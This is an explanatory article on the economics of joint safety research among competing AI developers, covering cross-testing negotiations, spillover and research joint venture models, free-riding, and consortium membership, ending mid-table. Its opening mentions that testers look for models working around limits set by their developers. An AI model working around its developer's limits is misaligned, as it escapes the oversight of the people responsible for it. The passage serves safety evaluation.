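# Why competing AI developers join or stay out of joint safety research

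## What does an AI developer decide when it considers joint safety research?

In joint pre-deployment testing, rival developers share access, methods or results to test the safety of an unreleased AI model, either directly or through a common tester. For example, a company can let its competitors test its new model before release, and can test theirs in return. The testers look for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user plan a cyberattack or working around the limits the developer has set. A rival's engineers may well find faults that the company's own staff missed, but they will also learn how good the unreleased model is. The alternative is to test alone, and much of the safety testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that build them, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

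In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a narrower exchange, having tested each other's released models once, in 2025. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, each company would have looked for vulnerabilities in the other's commercial models through an API (the interface through which outside software sends a model requests and receives its answers) and kept none of the data. The deal did not cover unreleased models. The companies probably did not sign it. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, uses only the word "neared" in its headline. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautioned that the agreement was not complete. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's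 AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped it at the contract stage. Ehsan's claim deserves some caution because it comes from a short article on an investor site.

Testing an unreleased model properly takes more than API access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show outside evaluators some combination of the following, depending on the evaluation: saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data, and conversations with the engineers responsible. None of the four evaluators is a rival developer. Even so, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to people familiar with similar talks, Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff might carry proprietary information to competitors. One precaution under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded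 at one company from working at another at the same time. A harder problem, according to another source, is that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Below, capability leakage means commercially useful knowledge about a model that a developer reveals by taking part in joint safety work. Where it enters a calculation as a cost, its symbol is ℓ.

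### Joining, contributing and admitting

Economists model arrangements of this sort as research joint ventures, agreements in which firms share research results while still competing to sell their products. A venture with several members, often run through a common body, is called a consortium. Firms in the venture are members, and competitors outside it are outsiders. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), on which much of the later theory builds, cites the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States and a Japanese chip programme as examples from the time.

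These ventures interest theorists because research leaks to other firms whether or not anyone agrees to share it. The spillover, written β, is the fraction of one firm's research results that reaches another firm without payment, and it runs from 0 to 1. If β is 0.5, research that cuts the inventor's cost of answering a query by 6 cents also cuts a competitor's cost by 3 cents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to expect sizeable spillovers from AI safety research: its product is mostly intangible, and economists find that intangible assets spill over more often than other kinds. The article also calls the output of a joint venture on safety research "essentially a public good", something that many can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who have not paid. This reasoning is an inference from intangible assets in general and does not give a value of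 β for, say, a new method of detecting deception in a model.

A developer considering a consortium must decide whether to join, how much to contribute, and whom to admit. These decisions are separate in the models.

If the other developers will go ahead anyway, a company deciding whether to join should compare membership with being outside a working consortium, not with a world in which no consortium exists. Some of the consortium's findings will reach the company even if it doesn't join, and a large β makes staying out more attractive.

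A company that joins must also decide how much to contribute, which can range from its best testers to very little. A developer free-rides when it benefits from others' research while contributing less or nothing, for example by running the tests a consortium has published and offering none of its own. Members can free-ride as well as outsiders, so a membership list is weak evidence of how much research each developer is doing.

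Members of a joint research group may have to decide whether to admit other firms. Any firm can join a group with open membership, but existing members can refuse a newcomer if membership is exclusive. A newcomer contributes research, but it also becomes a stronger competitor by joining and adds to coordination costs, the costs of running shared research, which usually rise with the number of members. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Whoever writes the rules of such a body has to decide who else can join.

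Together, the companies' decisions produce an equilibrium membership, the number of members at which membership stops changing under the rules of admission. Suppose three of five developers belong to a consortium, none of the three would do better by leaving, and neither of the other two is going to enter. Equilibrium membership is then three. Why the other two are outside cannot be inferred from this number alone. The members may have rejected their applications, or the two may never have applied because they can read the consortium's findings for free. Opening membership to all applicants would help in the first case but not in the second, which is why much of the theory of these ventures depends on distinguishing these cases.

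The welfare optimum is the number of members that maximises profits plus consumer benefit, minus any harm to third parties included in the model. Suppose a fourth developer's entry would cost the three existing members 10 each, earn the newcomer 5, save customers 50 and leave a fifth developer unaffected. Society would gain 25, so the optimum is at least four members, but the existing three would refuse the newcomer if they had the right to.

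### Sharing results and setting budgets together

"Cooperation in research" can mean two things, and the literature does not always make clear which. Firms may share results while each decides for itself how much to spend, or they may set their research budgets jointly to maximize their combined profits. Either can happen without the other. When the two firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model cooperate, they set their research levels jointly, but β does not change. Two AI developers that exchanged test results every month but never discussed spending would raise β between themselves and still set their budgets separately. A research joint venture, as defined above, requires only that firms share results.

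Sharing changes how widely a result spreads once it exists, while a joint budget changes how companies decide whether to fund the research. When two companies set their budgets together, they consider how the research would raise or lower each other's profits, which a company setting its budget alone ignores.

### Research first, then competition

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin set all this out as a game in two stages. In the opening stage, each of two firms chooses an amount of research, x. Research lowers the cost of producing a unit of the product, and through the spillover it lowers the rival's cost too, so that firm *i*, facing rival *j*, ends up with a unit cost of

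$$c_i = A - x_i - \beta x_j,$$

where A is the unit cost before any research. Research grows steeply more expensive: twice the cost reduction takes four times the money. That assumption stands for diminishing returns, and it keeps firms from researching without limit.

The firms then engage in Cournot competition. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The outcome is the pair of quantities at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantity. For an AI developer, output would be something like the number of queries it serves.

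One solves such a game backwards, first working out how much the firms would produce at every possible pair of unit costs, and then how much research each firm would choose, knowing how the market will respond. A firm's research budget therefore also affects its rival's output. A firm that cuts its own cost will produce more, which lowers the price and leads its rival to produce less. To the extent that the research spills over, it also lowers the rival's cost, and the rival competes harder. In the version with joint budgets, only the research stage changes, and the firms still compete over output. (The paper also works out what happens if they collude over output too, but they are then a monopoly rather than a research joint venture.) Models of membership add an earlier stage in which firms decide who joins.

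This fits safety research imperfectly, because a better test for dangerous behaviour does not necessarily make a model cheaper to run. It is still the place to start, since it shows clearly what a company loses when its rival gains.

### A rival's gain and a shared accident

This example uses invented numbers for two companies, A and B. The market price is 100 minus total output, and each company starts with a unit cost of 40. A makes a discovery that cuts unit cost by 6. The table shows the Cournot outcome before the discovery, after it if A keeps it secret, and after it if A shares it with B. Profits exclude the cost of the research.

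| | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discovery | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| A keeps it | 34 | 40 | 58 | 576 | 324 |
| A shares it | 34 | 34 | 56 | 484 | 484 |

Sharing costs A 92 because B becomes a tougher competitor, even though A's own technology is as good as before. B gains 160 and customers gain from the lower price, so the sum of profits and consumer benefit rises, but those gains go to others. The result changes if B has a discovery of equal value to offer. With one discovery each and no exchange, both companies earn 484. If they swap, both unit costs fall to 28 and both earn 576. A leading AI developer therefore has to ask whether it is among equals with something to trade, who can gain from a joint venture, or is a leader with nothing to learn, which would lose from one.

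The risk of an accident at B can give A a reason to share. Suppose that A's discovery also makes B's model safer, and lowers by ten percentage points the chance of a disaster at B that would cost A 1,000. Sharing then reduces A's expected losses by 100, a little more than the 92 it gives up in the market.

Why should B's accident cost A anything? The nuclear industry is the usual illustration. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, as OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recounts, American nuclear operators created and funded a body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. One operator's failure had damaged trust in all of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, the research paper behind that post, call this shared downside and put it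 into a simple inequality. A company does better to develop its systems responsibly when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Here p is the chance that the other company will also be responsible. The company's payoff is a if both are responsible, b if only it is, c if only the other is, and d if both cut corners. A worse industry-wide accident lowers d, which makes acting responsibly more attractive. "Low exposure", a smaller loss from being the only responsible company, has the same effect by raising b. This inequality describes a company's choice about its own precautions, which it could face without belonging to any consortium. A decision about joining also depends on factors the inequality leaves out, above all the leakage ℓ.

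Much of the damage from an accident would fall on people who are neither developers nor customers. If the disaster at B would also cost the public 5,000, then A's sharing spares the public an expected 500, but neither company's accounts include that benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this gap as a reason why companies may invest too little in reducing harm, and adds that firms that invest heavily may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Shared downside narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because each company counts only its own part of the loss.

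### Sharing findings and agreeing on pace

Joint safety research does not oblige a developer to slow down. Developers cooperate, in the words of OpenAI's post, "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". Askell and colleagues also argue that companies can stop competing to spend less on safety and still compete in research and development. Agreeing to delay a model or halt training is a separate and larger commitment, because a company that pauses gives up sales and perhaps its lead, while one that shares a test result gives up some information.

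The theory of how fast firms develop AI is also separate from the theory of shared research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither can influence, and once the leading system's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms therefore have reason to fear both a stronger rival and a common accident, but they have no research to share. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's game includes shared research but no disaster, so a finding about one model does not carry over to the other without further argument.

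In practice, too, governments and companies have kept cooperation on safety separate from agreements on speed. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them on safety controls, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it contains no commitment on speed. American antitrust law gives companies a further reason for caution. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several forms of collaboration, including cross-testing, sharing incidents and methods, pooling computing power, and an agreed "developmental pause". Exchanging sensitive information can raise antitrust concerns, but courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without this weighing, and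 on Felstead's reading a contract to pause development risks falling under that rule. A company that pauses on its own, with no understanding with its rivals, runs little antitrust risk.

Some schemes would combine joint safety research with a commitment to pause development. In one proposal that Felstead examines, every developer hires the same outside auditor, and when one company's model fails the auditor's tests, the others must also pause certain work. The testing alone would be ordinary joint safety research. Because the pause clause lets a rival's failure interrupt a company's own development, the company would want to know much more about the tests and the other members before signing.

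## How do spillovers change what rivals spend on research?

Two rivals that set their research budgets together may spend more or less than they would separately. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, this depends on whether one firm's research helps or hurts the other. In the earlier example, company A's discovery cut B's profit from 400 to 324 if A kept it secret, and raised it to 484 if A shared it. If half of the discovery leaks to B, B's unit cost falls by 3. This exactly offsets the sales B loses to a stronger A, so B still earns 400.

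So when β is below one half, each firm's research hurts the other, and two firms that care about their combined profits will do less research than two that each care only about their own. When β is above one half, they will do more. For now, both firms in the model must take part in whatever arrangement is in force.

### Solving the two-firm model

The market price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. Firm *i*'s unit cost is A − x_i − βx_j, as before. The firm must spend γx_i²/2 on research to cut its own unit cost by x_i, so a larger γ means more expensive research.

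The solution starts with the market, where each firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. For firm *i* that happens when a − 2bq_i − bq_j equals its unit cost. Combining this with the same condition for firm *j* gives

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)\,x_i + (2\beta-1)\,x_j}{3b}.$$

In this formula, a firm's own research raises its output in proportion to 2 − β. The 2 comes from the firm's lower cost, and β is subtracted because the leak strengthens its rival. The rival's research affects the firm's output in proportion to 2β − 1, because the leak adds 2β by lowering the firm's cost and the rival's own improvement subtracts 1. These two effects cancel when β = 1/2.

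At these outputs a firm's margin on each unit is bq_i, so its profit after paying for research is

$$\pi_i = \frac{\left[(a-A) + (2-\beta)\,x_i + (2\beta-1)\,x_j\right]^2}{9b} - \frac{\gamma x_i^2}{2}.$$

Next comes the research budget. A firm that decides alone adds research until the last bit costs as much as it earns:

$$\frac{2(2-\beta)}{9b}\left[(a-A) + (2-\beta)\,x_i + (2\beta-1)\,x_j\right] = \gamma x_i.$$

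The firms are identical, so both choose the same x, and the square bracket shrinks to (a − A) + (1 + β)x. Solving for x gives

$$x_{\text{separate}} = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5\,b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}.$$

If the firms set their budgets to maximise combined profit, they also count what *i*'s research does to *j*. That adds 2β − 1 to the 2 − β at the front of the condition, which makes 1 + β, and the answer becomes

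$$x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5\,b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2}.$$

The formula for joint budgets is the same except that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. A larger value there raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so joint budgets raise research exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when β exceeds 1/2.

Suppose a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. When the spillover β is 0.2, firms with separate budgets each do 11.4 units of research, and firms with a joint budget each do 7.2. At β = 0.5, both do 9.5. At β = 0.8, firms with separate budgets each do 7.6, and firms with a joint budget each do 12.2.

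An externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker ignores, and a firm's research has two opposed ones on its rivals. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) calls the harm that research does to rivals through the market a competitive spillover, and the help that rivals get from leaked knowledge a technological spillover. β refers only to the second. Kamien, Muller and Zang divide the effects differently, in terms that Hinloopen (1998) explains in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*. Their "competitive-advantage externality" is the damage an innovator suffers when its results strengthen a competitor. A firm allows for this even when it decides alone, which is why firms that set their budgets separately spend less as β rises. Their "combined-profits externality" is the effect of a firm's research on everyone's profits, which firms take into account only when they set a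 joint budget.

### Who gains from a joint budget

Two equal firms can't lose by setting their research budgets jointly, because they could always agree on the amounts they would have chosen separately. Joint budgets can still hurt their customers. When spillovers are low (β = 0.2), a joint budget raises each firm's profit from 1,177 to 1,208 but lowers total surplus, the sum of profits and consumer benefit, from 5,223 to 5,041. When spillovers are high (β = 0.8), profit rises from 1,320 to 1,355 and total surplus from 5,510 to 6,015. Because the firms gain in both cases, their eagerness to coordinate research is poor evidence that the public will benefit.

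Even at β = 0.8, the joint research budget is far too small from society's point of view, because the firms ignore what their customers gain. A planner who controlled both research and output would choose 37.8 units of research per firm, about three times the 12.2 that the firms choose. More research isn't enough on its own, though. If the firms also colluded over output, each would do 14.1 units of research, because a monopoly keeps more of what the research earns, but they would sell only 62.7 units in total, compared with 81.3 when they coordinate research alone.

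The 1988 paper mistakenly ranked full collusion closest to the social optimum for research even when spillovers are small. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in the erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, corrected an inverted inequality. After the correction, firms that do not cooperate at all come closest to the optimum when spillovers are small. The threshold of one half did not change.

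### Sharing results, budgets, both or neither

Firms can also share their results, with or without a joint budget. Kamien, Muller and Zang compared all four combinations of joint or separate budgets and shared or unshared results in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992). They call a joint budget without shared results an "R&D cartel" and a joint budget with shared results an "RJV cartel".

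The 1988 formulas can be used for all four cases because full sharing is equivalent to setting β to 1 (Hinloopen, 1994, *Subsidising Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*). The table uses the numbers above and assumes that β is 0.2 when firms do not share.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
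| Neither | 11.4 | 13.6 | 124.2 | 1,177 | 5,223 |
| Joint budgets only (R&D cartel) | 7.2 | 8.7 | 127.5 | 1,208 | 5,041 |
| Shared results only (research joint venture) | 6.3 | 12.5 | 125.0 | 1,328 | 5,469 |
| Both (RJV cartel) | 14.3 | 28.6 | 114.3 | 1,429 | 6,531 |

A venture in which firms share everything but keep separate research budgets cuts research almost in half. Each firm pays for all of its own research, which lowers its rival's costs as much as its own and so gives it no advantage. In the formula, 2 − β falls to 1. Kamien and colleagues also find, in their own model, that this kind of venture slows technological improvement and raises prices compared with independent research.

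Adding a joint budget reverses the result. Each discovery still reaches both firms, but they now count both gains when they set their spending, and 1 + β rises to 2. In Kamien and colleagues' model, this arrangement gives the highest total surplus when firms compete over quantities, and in most cases when they compete over prices. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) summarises that work and adds that the arrangement brings lower prices and higher profits than any of the other three.

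In the row for shared results alone, the firms are better off than with no cooperation even though they do much less research. Each firm's research spending falls by 70%, from 258 to 78, while the reduction in unit cost shrinks by only 8%. Total surplus also rises. Hinloopen finds that this kind of venture raises total surplus as long as β was no higher than about 0.6 beforehand. A consortium has therefore not necessarily failed if its members spend less on research.

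However, that favourable result rests on the generous assumption that two laboratories never discover the same thing. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model adds the laboratories' results together, so two that each cut unit cost by x and share their results achieve a cut of 2x, while together spending half of what a single laboratory would need to. Kamien and colleagues avoid this assumption by adding spending together instead. In their model, as described in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004), a firm's cost reduction depends on its own spending plus the fraction of its rival's spending that spills over, with diminishing returns to the total.

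If spending is added up in this second way, and a laboratory working alone faces the same research costs as before, unit cost falls by 11.1 with no cooperation (total surplus 5,075), 7.1 with joint budgets only (4,932), 5.9 with shared results only (4,913), and 12.5 with both (5,313). Doing both is still best, but by a much smaller margin, and sharing results alone drops from second place to last. Applying these models to a real consortium therefore requires knowing how much the members' work would overlap, as well as how much of it spills over.

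### Free-riding among members

When two firms pool their research spending and both use all the results, the model determines only their total spending. One firm could pay for all of the research and the other for none, and neither would gain by changing its budget. A firm can therefore free-ride completely even in a venture that includes the whole industry.

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied this problem for any number of firms. He found that royalty-free cross-licensing agreements, which let members use each other's results without paying, always lower innovation, even though sharing makes each unit of research more useful.

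His remedy is for members to share the costs as well. Each firm pays a fraction s of its own research bill, and the other members split the rest. According to edegan.com's notes on the paper, *Katz (1986)* (2016), sharing costs can raise research if leaks stay the same, but sharing more knowledge can lower it if each firm pays for its own research. If all n firms in an industry share their results completely, setting s to 1/n leads them to do the amount of research that maximises their combined profits.

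In the two-firm example, each firm would pay half of its own research bill and half of its rival's. Each firm gets only half of the combined benefit of its research, but it would also bear only half of the cost, so research would rise from 6.3 to 14.3 units, the same as under a joint budget. Each firm could still decide how much to spend, but would need to be able to check what the other had spent. Invoices make this easier for computing power than for the attention of a company's best engineers.

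The same device can also reduce research. If no knowledge leaks, members would maximise their profits by setting s above 1, so that a firm pays its rivals a penalty whenever it does research. With β at 0 in the example, the firms would choose s = 2, and research would fall from 12.5 units to 5.9. Katz concludes that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, knowledge would leak even without an agreement, members can share much of what they learn, and the research is basic rather than close to a product.

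### When the firms and products differ

The threshold of one half comes from a model in which two equal firms sell identical products, demand is linear, and research lowers costs. Researchers have challenged each of these assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

Under quantity competition, rivalry is most intense when the firms' products are identical. If a unit sold by the rival instead lowers a firm's price only half as much as a unit of its own, the harm that research does through the market is also halved, and the same calculation gives a threshold of β = 1/4. For unrelated products the threshold is zero, so a joint budget raises research if there is any leak. Katz and Ordover also conclude that agreements between makers of close substitutes are the most likely to cut research. Hinloopen extended the 1988 model to differentiated products and more firms, and finds that the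 effect of cooperation depends on how different the products are and how many firms there are. A joint budget therefore needs a higher β to increase research when two AI developers compete for the same customers than when they serve different markets.

Price competition also changes the incentive to do research. In the original model, a firm whose research stays mostly secret gains an extra benefit, because its rival responds to the firm's lower cost by producing less. In *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, Leahy and Neary allow for many firms and more general demand, and show that this benefit normally disappears when firms compete on price. The rival then responds by cutting its own price, which reduces the gain from research even if none of it leaks. They also find that cooperation always raises the firms' profits, and infer that policies to encourage it are probably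 redundant. That inference holds for an industry of equal firms that all cooperate, but is less certain when a firm can stay out and still benefit from what the others learn.

Katz and Ordover find a similar pattern in a model where firms race for a patent instead of doing research to lower their costs. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that each percentage point a firm adds to its own chance of winning takes 0.2 points off its rival's. If patents are strong and the loser forfeits 30, each point lowers the rival's expected payoff by 0.2 because the rival is less likely to win, and by another 0.3 because it is more likely to lose. A joint budget will then reduce research. If patents are weak and the loser gains 30 by copying the winner, each point raises the rival's expected payoff by 0.1 overall, and a joint budget will increase research. Strong patents therefore have the same effect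 as a low β in the cost model. Lambertini and Rossini return to cost-reducing research but assume that no amount of spending can bring unit cost to zero, and they find the same threshold. Joint budgets produce more total surplus than separate ones only if β exceeds one half, although a single shared laboratory does better than either at every β.

The assumption of equal firms is harder to relax. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, gives each firm its own spillover rate. A firm with a low rate whose competitor has a high one prefers ordinary competition to sharing results and setting budgets jointly, presumably because it already learns much from its competitor and gives little away. In his model, firms do both when their rates are similar, compete when the rates are moderately different, and set joint budgets without sharing results when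 the gap is wide. An AI developer with much better security than its rivals may be in the position of the low-spillover firm.

O'Sullivan's *Less is More?* reports a result by Salant and Shaffer that, even when the firms in a venture are equal, both profits and total surplus can rise if one does more research than the other. The firm that does more research has lower costs and produces more of the output, and the gain can outweigh the expense of concentrating the research. This happens only if research is cheap. At γ = 4, the value used in the examples here, equal budgets are still the most profitable.

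The least realistic assumption seems to be that β is fixed. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin recommend explaining β within the model. They expect general, early-stage research to leak more than work on a particular product, and knowledge to spread more easily between members of an agreement than between firms without one. Complete sharing might require something like integrated laboratories, so a consortium that only circulates reports could leave β well below 1.

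Spillovers may not discourage research at all. Katz and Ordover cite work by Levin, who found that high spillovers did not necessarily go with less research among the firms he studied. What a firm learns from others can make its own research more productive, so it may choose to do more. The model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin may exaggerate how much spillovers reduce research, because in it a rival's results save a firm money but don't make its own research more productive.

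## How many companies join when members can refuse newcomers?

If an industry has only two companies, a research venture must include both, but in an industry of five, three could form a venture and keep the other two out. Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, modelled this choice for an industry of any size in which one venture can form. Members share all their research results, and a fraction of every firm's research also reaches firms it has no agreement with. She finds that the venture's equilibrium size is usually below the optimum, which in her model is the whole industry. She recommends that governments encourage industry-wide agreements in high-technology industries.

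A newcomer brings research to the venture but becomes a stronger competitor by using the other members' research. This exchange favors the newcomer more as the venture grows, because each newcomer contributes one laboratory's results, while a third member receives the results of two laboratories and a tenth receives those of nine. Beyond a critical size, admitting another firm lowers each existing member's profit, so members who can refuse newcomers stop admitting them, even if every outsider would like to join.

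### A venture from which nothing leaks

*Coordination Costs* (Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak, 2006) models the case where no research leaks out of the venture. Companies can then learn from the venture only by joining, so free-riding by outsiders cannot explain membership below the optimum.

The model extends d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two stages to n firms. The price is P = a − Q, and K = a − A is the size of the market less the unit cost before any research. Each of the k members does x_m units of research. Because members share everything, the unit cost of each falls by kx_m, while an outsider's falls only by its own research, x_o. When n firms compete over output, a firm's sales rise by n/(n + 1) for each unit that it takes off its own cost and fall by 1/(n + 1) for each unit that any competitor takes off. A member and an outsider therefore sell

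$$q_m = \frac{K + k(n-k+1)\,x_m - (n-k)\,x_o}{n+1}, \qquad q_o = \frac{K + (k+1)\,x_o - k^2 x_m}{n+1}.$$

Most of what follows comes from the term k(n − k + 1), where n is the number of firms and k is the number that have joined the venture. It measures how much a member's sales rise when every member does one more unit of research. The first factor, k, grows with the venture because each member can use the results of more laboratories. The second, n − k + 1, shrinks because more of the member's competitors get the same fall in cost. With five firms, the product is 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 as k goes from one to five. It is largest at k = (n + 1)/2, when about half the industry has joined.

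Members set a joint budget that maximises profit per member, and each outsider sets its own. Both add research until the last bit costs as much as it earns:

$$\frac{2k(n-k+1)}{n+1}\,q_m = g(k)\,x_m, \qquad \frac{2n}{n+1}\,q_o = \gamma\,x_o.$$

An outsider pays γx_o²/2 for its research, as before. A member pays g(k)x_m²/2, where g(k) equals γ if there are no coordination costs and is higher if there are. A firm's profit is its output squared minus its research costs.

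Falvey and colleagues set three conditions for a venture of k members to be an equilibrium. Each member must earn more than it would in a venture of k − 1, or the members would prefer a smaller venture. Each must earn more than it would in a venture of k + 1, or they would admit another firm. Each must also earn more than it would as an outsider facing the remaining k − 1 members, or it would leave.

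These conditions assume that outsiders want to join. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, drops that assumption. He also counts a venture as stable when its members would welcome another firm but no outsider wants to join, so his model can show whether members or outsiders are limiting membership.

### Five firms, three members

Falvey and colleagues set γ at 285 in their simulations. The table applies their formulas to five firms with no coordination costs. K is 100, as in the earlier two-firm example, but its value does not affect the comparison because every profit is proportional to K².

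| Members | Research per member | Fall in a member's unit cost | Profit per member | Profit per outsider | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no venture) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 277.0 | 277.0 | 4,863.8 |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.315 | 279.7 | 274.6 | 4,868.0 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.534 | 281.1 | 269.7 | 4,880.1 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.631 | 280.8 | 265.2 | 4,896.9 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.490 | 279.1 | none left | 4,902.0 |

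Profit per member is highest with three members, while total surplus is highest with five. No member of a group of three would gain by leaving, since its profit would fall from 281.1 to 274.6. The two outsiders earn 269.7 each, and either would earn 280.8 as a fourth member. But admitting one would lower each existing member's profit by 0.4, so the members refuse, and this is the only reason the group stays below five.

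Once the fifth firm joins, research no longer gives members an advantage over any competitor, and research per member drops from 0.158 to 0.098. The first four members end up with higher unit costs than they had without the fifth, and customers are slightly worse off. Total surplus still rises, because the firms spend less than half as much on research as before and the fifth firm now has the same technology as the others.

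These differences are small because research is very expensive in this example. Here γ is 285, compared with 4 in the two-firm example, and no firm cuts its unit cost by even 1 in a market where K is 100. Falvey and colleagues chose 285 because they needed a value that would work for industries of up to 30 firms. The value must exceed 8(n + 1)²/27 to guarantee a stable solution in which outsiders stay active, and that threshold is 284.7 for 30 firms but only 10.7 for five.

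With γ at 20, membership is worth much more to the same five firms. When three are members, each earns 343 and each outsider only 148. A fourth member would earn 332, but the three would still refuse it because each of them would lose 11. Total surplus is now highest with four members (5,532, against 5,502 with five), because research falls when the fifth joins, and customers lose more from this than the firms save. The five firms' combined profits, however, are highest when all of them are members. This difference matters for interpreting Poyago-Theotoky's result because, according to Atallah, she measured welfare by the industry's profits alone.

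### Buying a way in

In the example where γ is 285, a fourth member would gain 11.0 from joining, while the three existing members would lose a combined 1.2. The newcomer could therefore pay them a membership fee that left all four better off. Refusing it would then be a failure to bargain that is easy to fix.

*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) shows that fees do not always work. Firms in the model do not choose how much research to do. Each brings one unit of know-how to a venture, and members can use all the know-how in it. In the simplest case, which Yi takes from Bloch, each unit of know-how lowers each member's unit cost by 1.

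Suppose K is again 100 and nine of ten firms have formed a venture. Each member earns 113 and the excluded firm earns 7. If it joined, each of the ten firms would earn 100. Joining would cut the newcomer's unit cost by 9 but each existing member's by only 1. The newcomer would gain 93, but the nine members would lose 118 in total, so it could not afford a fee large enough to persuade them to admit it. Total surplus would still rise by 137 because customers would gain from the lower price.

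Instead of waiting for admission, the two outsiders in the five-firm example could form their own venture. Bloch finds that when several ventures can form and each needs the consent of all its members, the largest contains about three quarters of the industry and the remaining firms form another. With ten firms, the split is eight and two. In the single-venture model, only about half the firms join. Falvey and colleagues also expect ventures to grow larger when outsiders can group together, because each member admitted is one fewer for a rival venture. In Greenlee (2005), *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, partners share research but don't maximise joint profits. In this model, large consortia are more profitable than small ones, and when members can limit entry, at most three ventures form over much of the range of spillovers.

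The number of firms left out of the largest venture depends on how much each further contribution of know-how adds. If each adds more than the one before, Yi finds that the members may want the whole industry inside. If each adds less, more ventures form. In his example of the second case, an industry of three to seven firms forms one venture that excludes a single firm, and an industry of eight to 36 firms splits into three groups, one of them a lone firm. Overlapping research would lead to more ventures, because another laboratory adds little to what the members already know.

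Exclusion can also do society substantial harm. With four firms and K at only 6, Yi puts the loss at 21.5% of the greatest possible surplus. In the five-firm example with γ at 285, the loss from stopping at three members is less than 0.5%. The difference comes mainly from how much the shared knowledge is worth relative to the market.

Protecting their own investments may be a better reason for members to refuse newcomers than keeping competitors weak. Yi recounts an antitrust case in which Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, complained that the Visa joint venture had denied it membership. Visa replied that its rules protected the investments its members had already made in the network, and that admitting Dean Witter would reduce competition between the two card networks. A company that expected to share its results with any latecomer might do less research. Yi's model cannot show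 this effect, because it assumes that firms already have their know-how.

In the model in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998), members choose their research budgets. When spillovers are high, the industry does more research if members can refuse newcomers than if any firm can join. The optimum is still a coalition of the whole industry, but it rarely forms under either rule because some firms prefer to free-ride.

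### Larger industries and coordination costs

A venture with many members is also harder to run. Falvey and colleagues cite Dyer and Powell's interviews with participants in 18 publicly funded joint ventures related to car manufacturing. One participant said that there were too many partners and that meetings had to be scheduled a year ahead. Members who keep separate laboratories must also make sure they don't duplicate one another's work.

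To represent this, Falvey and colleagues let the cost of research inside the venture rise with membership, so that g(k) = γk^δ. When δ is 0, coordination costs nothing, and three members together pay a third of what one firm would pay alone for the same fall in unit cost. When δ is 1, research in each member's laboratory costs three times as much, so the venture's total cost equals that of a single firm. Members still save money because each pays a third of the total and uses all of the results.

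In the five-firm example, setting δ to 1 cuts research per member in a venture of three from 0.178 to 0.059, less than an outsider's 0.097. Profit per member falls from 281.1 to 278.2, only slightly above the 277.0 that every firm would earn with no venture. The change raises each outsider's profit from 269.7 to 275.7.

The next table gives some of the simulated sizes that Falvey and colleagues report, rounded to whole firms. Each cell lists the equilibrium size, then the optimal size.

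| Firms in the industry | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
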